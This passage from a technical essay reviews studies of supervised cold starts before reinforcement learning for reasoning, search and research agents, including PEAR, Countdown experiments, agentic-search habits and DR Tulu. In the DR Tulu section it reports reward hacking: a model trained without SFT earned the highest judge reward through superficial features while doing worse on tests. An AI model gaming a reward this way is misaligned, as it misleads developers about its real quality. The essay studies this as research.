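### Differences that survive RL

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also changed how much the student learns from each token of a trace. Their method, PEAR, replaces the 0 or 1 of a loss mask with the weight

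G_t = γ^(T−t) ∏ p(y_j) / p_T(y_j), for j from t + 1 to T

where T is the length of the trace, p is the student's probability for a token and p_T is the teacher's. The factor γ, set to 0.999, reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. A token gets a low weight if the student is unlikely to write what follows it. During RL, the student learns from its own attempts, so it would seldom reach that passage anyway.

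Limiting each ratio stops one token from dominating the weight. A token whose ratio is at the lower limit multiplies the weight by e^−0.08. If 20 of the following tokens are at that limit and the rest have a ratio of 1, the weight is e^−1.6, or about 0.2, before applying the factor γ.

With the same traces and the same GRPO training, the students ended far apart on a second set of logic games:

| Student | GRPO only | Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
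|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

The largest gains in mathematics are less convincing. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1% on AIME 2024 after ordinary SFT and GRPO, and 14% with PEAR. DeepSeek had reported 28.9% for that model before any of this training, so unless different test settings explain the gap, the training made the model worse in both cases, though less so with PEAR.

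A poor cold start can also be worse than none. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about videos. With RL alone, the model scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4 on three tests. With SFT on a public set of video reasoning traces before the same kind of RL, it scored only 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5, lower than before any of this training on all three. The paper attributes the drop to low-quality traces. RL did not recover the lost performance here, even though the starting model was already good at the task.

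### Useful habits in wrong traces

A student model can still learn something useful for RL from a trace with a wrong answer. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter models identical RL training on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama seldom did. After SFT on traces with these behaviors, Llama matched Qwen.

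Traces with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Chandra and colleagues had found correct traces about twice as good as wrong ones on Countdown, but they tested after SFT alone. The comparison is loose because the models and traces differ, but it suggests that RL can remove even a large disadvantage from SFT on wrong answers.

Learning the format of a reasoning trace was not enough on Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on traces with empty or placeholder reasoning, and it reached no more than 30–35% after RL. A GSM8K problem needs a few calculations in the right order, which OLMo-2-1B could already do some of the time. Countdown requires trying combinations and abandoning those that fail, and Llama had to learn that habit from the traces.

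The same pattern appears in tool use. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write trajectories for questions that require web search (*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*). They looked for four habits: checking information against several sources, judging how reliable a source is, changing the search strategy, and correcting earlier mistakes. Each training set for Qwen3-1.7B contained 20,000 steps. The scores are averages over three tests.

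| Trajectories used for SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random selection | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers only | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four habits | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four habits, correct answers | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four habits, wrong answers | 9.3 | 23.5 |

Training on traces with correct answers gave a 2-point advantage after SFT, but the advantage disappeared after RL. Selecting traces for the four habits lowered the score after SFT but raised it after RL. Differences of a point or so mean little here, because each student was trained only once and the one trained on the mixed set scored lower than those trained on the correct set or the wrong set.

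The student without SFT learned the correct format for tool calls within 20 RL steps, but it stopped improving much earlier than the others. The cold start therefore helped with more than format. RL didn't instill the missing habits, and most became rarer during training. Jin and colleagues rewarded the habits directly, which made them more common but lowered scores on two of the three tests.

### Cold starts for research agents

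*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long, cited research reports. For the cold start, GPT-5 generated trajectories that included searches and web pages. The developers removed trajectories with faulty formatting or wrong answers to short-answer questions, which left 16,000. During RL, a model judge scored each report against a list of criteria that another model updated as training went on.

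With search tools but no further training, the model averaged 31.9 on four tests. SFT raised the average to 53.9, and RL then raised it to 65.6. Shao and colleagues also tested how SFT affects later RL by running the same RL from several starting points for up to 4,000 steps. The model that skipped SFT improved a great deal but ended below one that had first trained on 5% of the SFT data, or about 800 trajectories. The model trained on the full SFT set ended highest.

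Adding a round of SFT on the student's own best trajectories slightly improved its score before RL but lowered its final score on two of the three tests used for the comparison.

The run without SFT earned the highest reward during RL and made far more tool calls, but it did much worse on the tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that when all of a model's reports are poor, the judge may choose between them based on superficial features, which RL then reinforces. A wrong answer to a GSM8K problem can't earn a reward in this way.

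The DR Tulu experiments vary the amount and source of the SFT data but not the number of errors in it. They show that a cold start matters for this task, but they don't show that a builder must remove every flawed trajectory.

Meituan judges a cold start by measuring the model's skill on the tasks chosen for RL and having people inspect how varied its reasoning paths are, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*. Meituan also calculates pass@k on standard benchmarks, but only for reference.

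Meituan's filters are nevertheless strict. A tool-use trajectory has to reach the right final state, and failed calls and badly formatted turns within it are excluded from the loss. A search trajectory has to verify every condition in the question, which rules out lucky guesses based on partial evidence. Meituan doesn't report RL results without these filters, so the recipe shows what the developer of a 560-billion-parameter model considers worthwhile, but not how much each filter contributes.

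### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement, because it determines how often RL samples a successful attempt. After SFT on fully corrupted GSM8K solutions, average pass@2 was 13.80%, so at least 7% of single attempts succeeded. If those successes were spread evenly over the problems, 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one. On a long task that the student almost never completes, hardly any groups would contain a success. Flawed traces that only slow RL on easy problems could therefore stop it on hard ones.

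*Wan-R1* (2026), which trains a model to solve puzzles by generating video, explains that RL without SFT had too little to learn from because the base model rarely produced anything that earned the strict reward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier research in which SFT similarly supplies abilities that are hard to discover through RL on difficult problems.

Which traces help also depends on what the student lacks. OLMo-2-1B mainly needed to learn a layout, so eight traces with absurd sums were enough. Llama needed to learn to search for solutions on Countdown, and the web agents needed to learn to check sources and recover from mistakes. A trace can show these skills even if its final answer is wrong, and some correct traces may not show them at all. Filtering by answer would therefore have removed useful examples in both experiments.

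The reward determines which errors RL can correct after SFT. An exact check consistently penalises wrong answers but doesn't penalise bad reasoning that leads to right ones. A judge can assess more than the answer, but it can also reward the wrong things, as it seems to have done in the DR Tulu run without SFT. The case for careful traces is therefore stronger when the reward can't measure the quality the builder cares about.

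More SFT is not always safer, even on hard tasks. *SPEAR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B did best on MATH when 30% of the data went to SFT and the rest to RL, though each example added to SFT left one fewer for RL. A builder can compare cold starts by pass@k on the RL tasks, but a short RL trial may not show which is best. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest, and some of DR Tulu's test scores stayed flat for a long time before rising. Its SFT took 136 GPU-hours and its final RL run took 27,000, so discovering a poor cold start late in RL would waste far more compute than training a second one would use.
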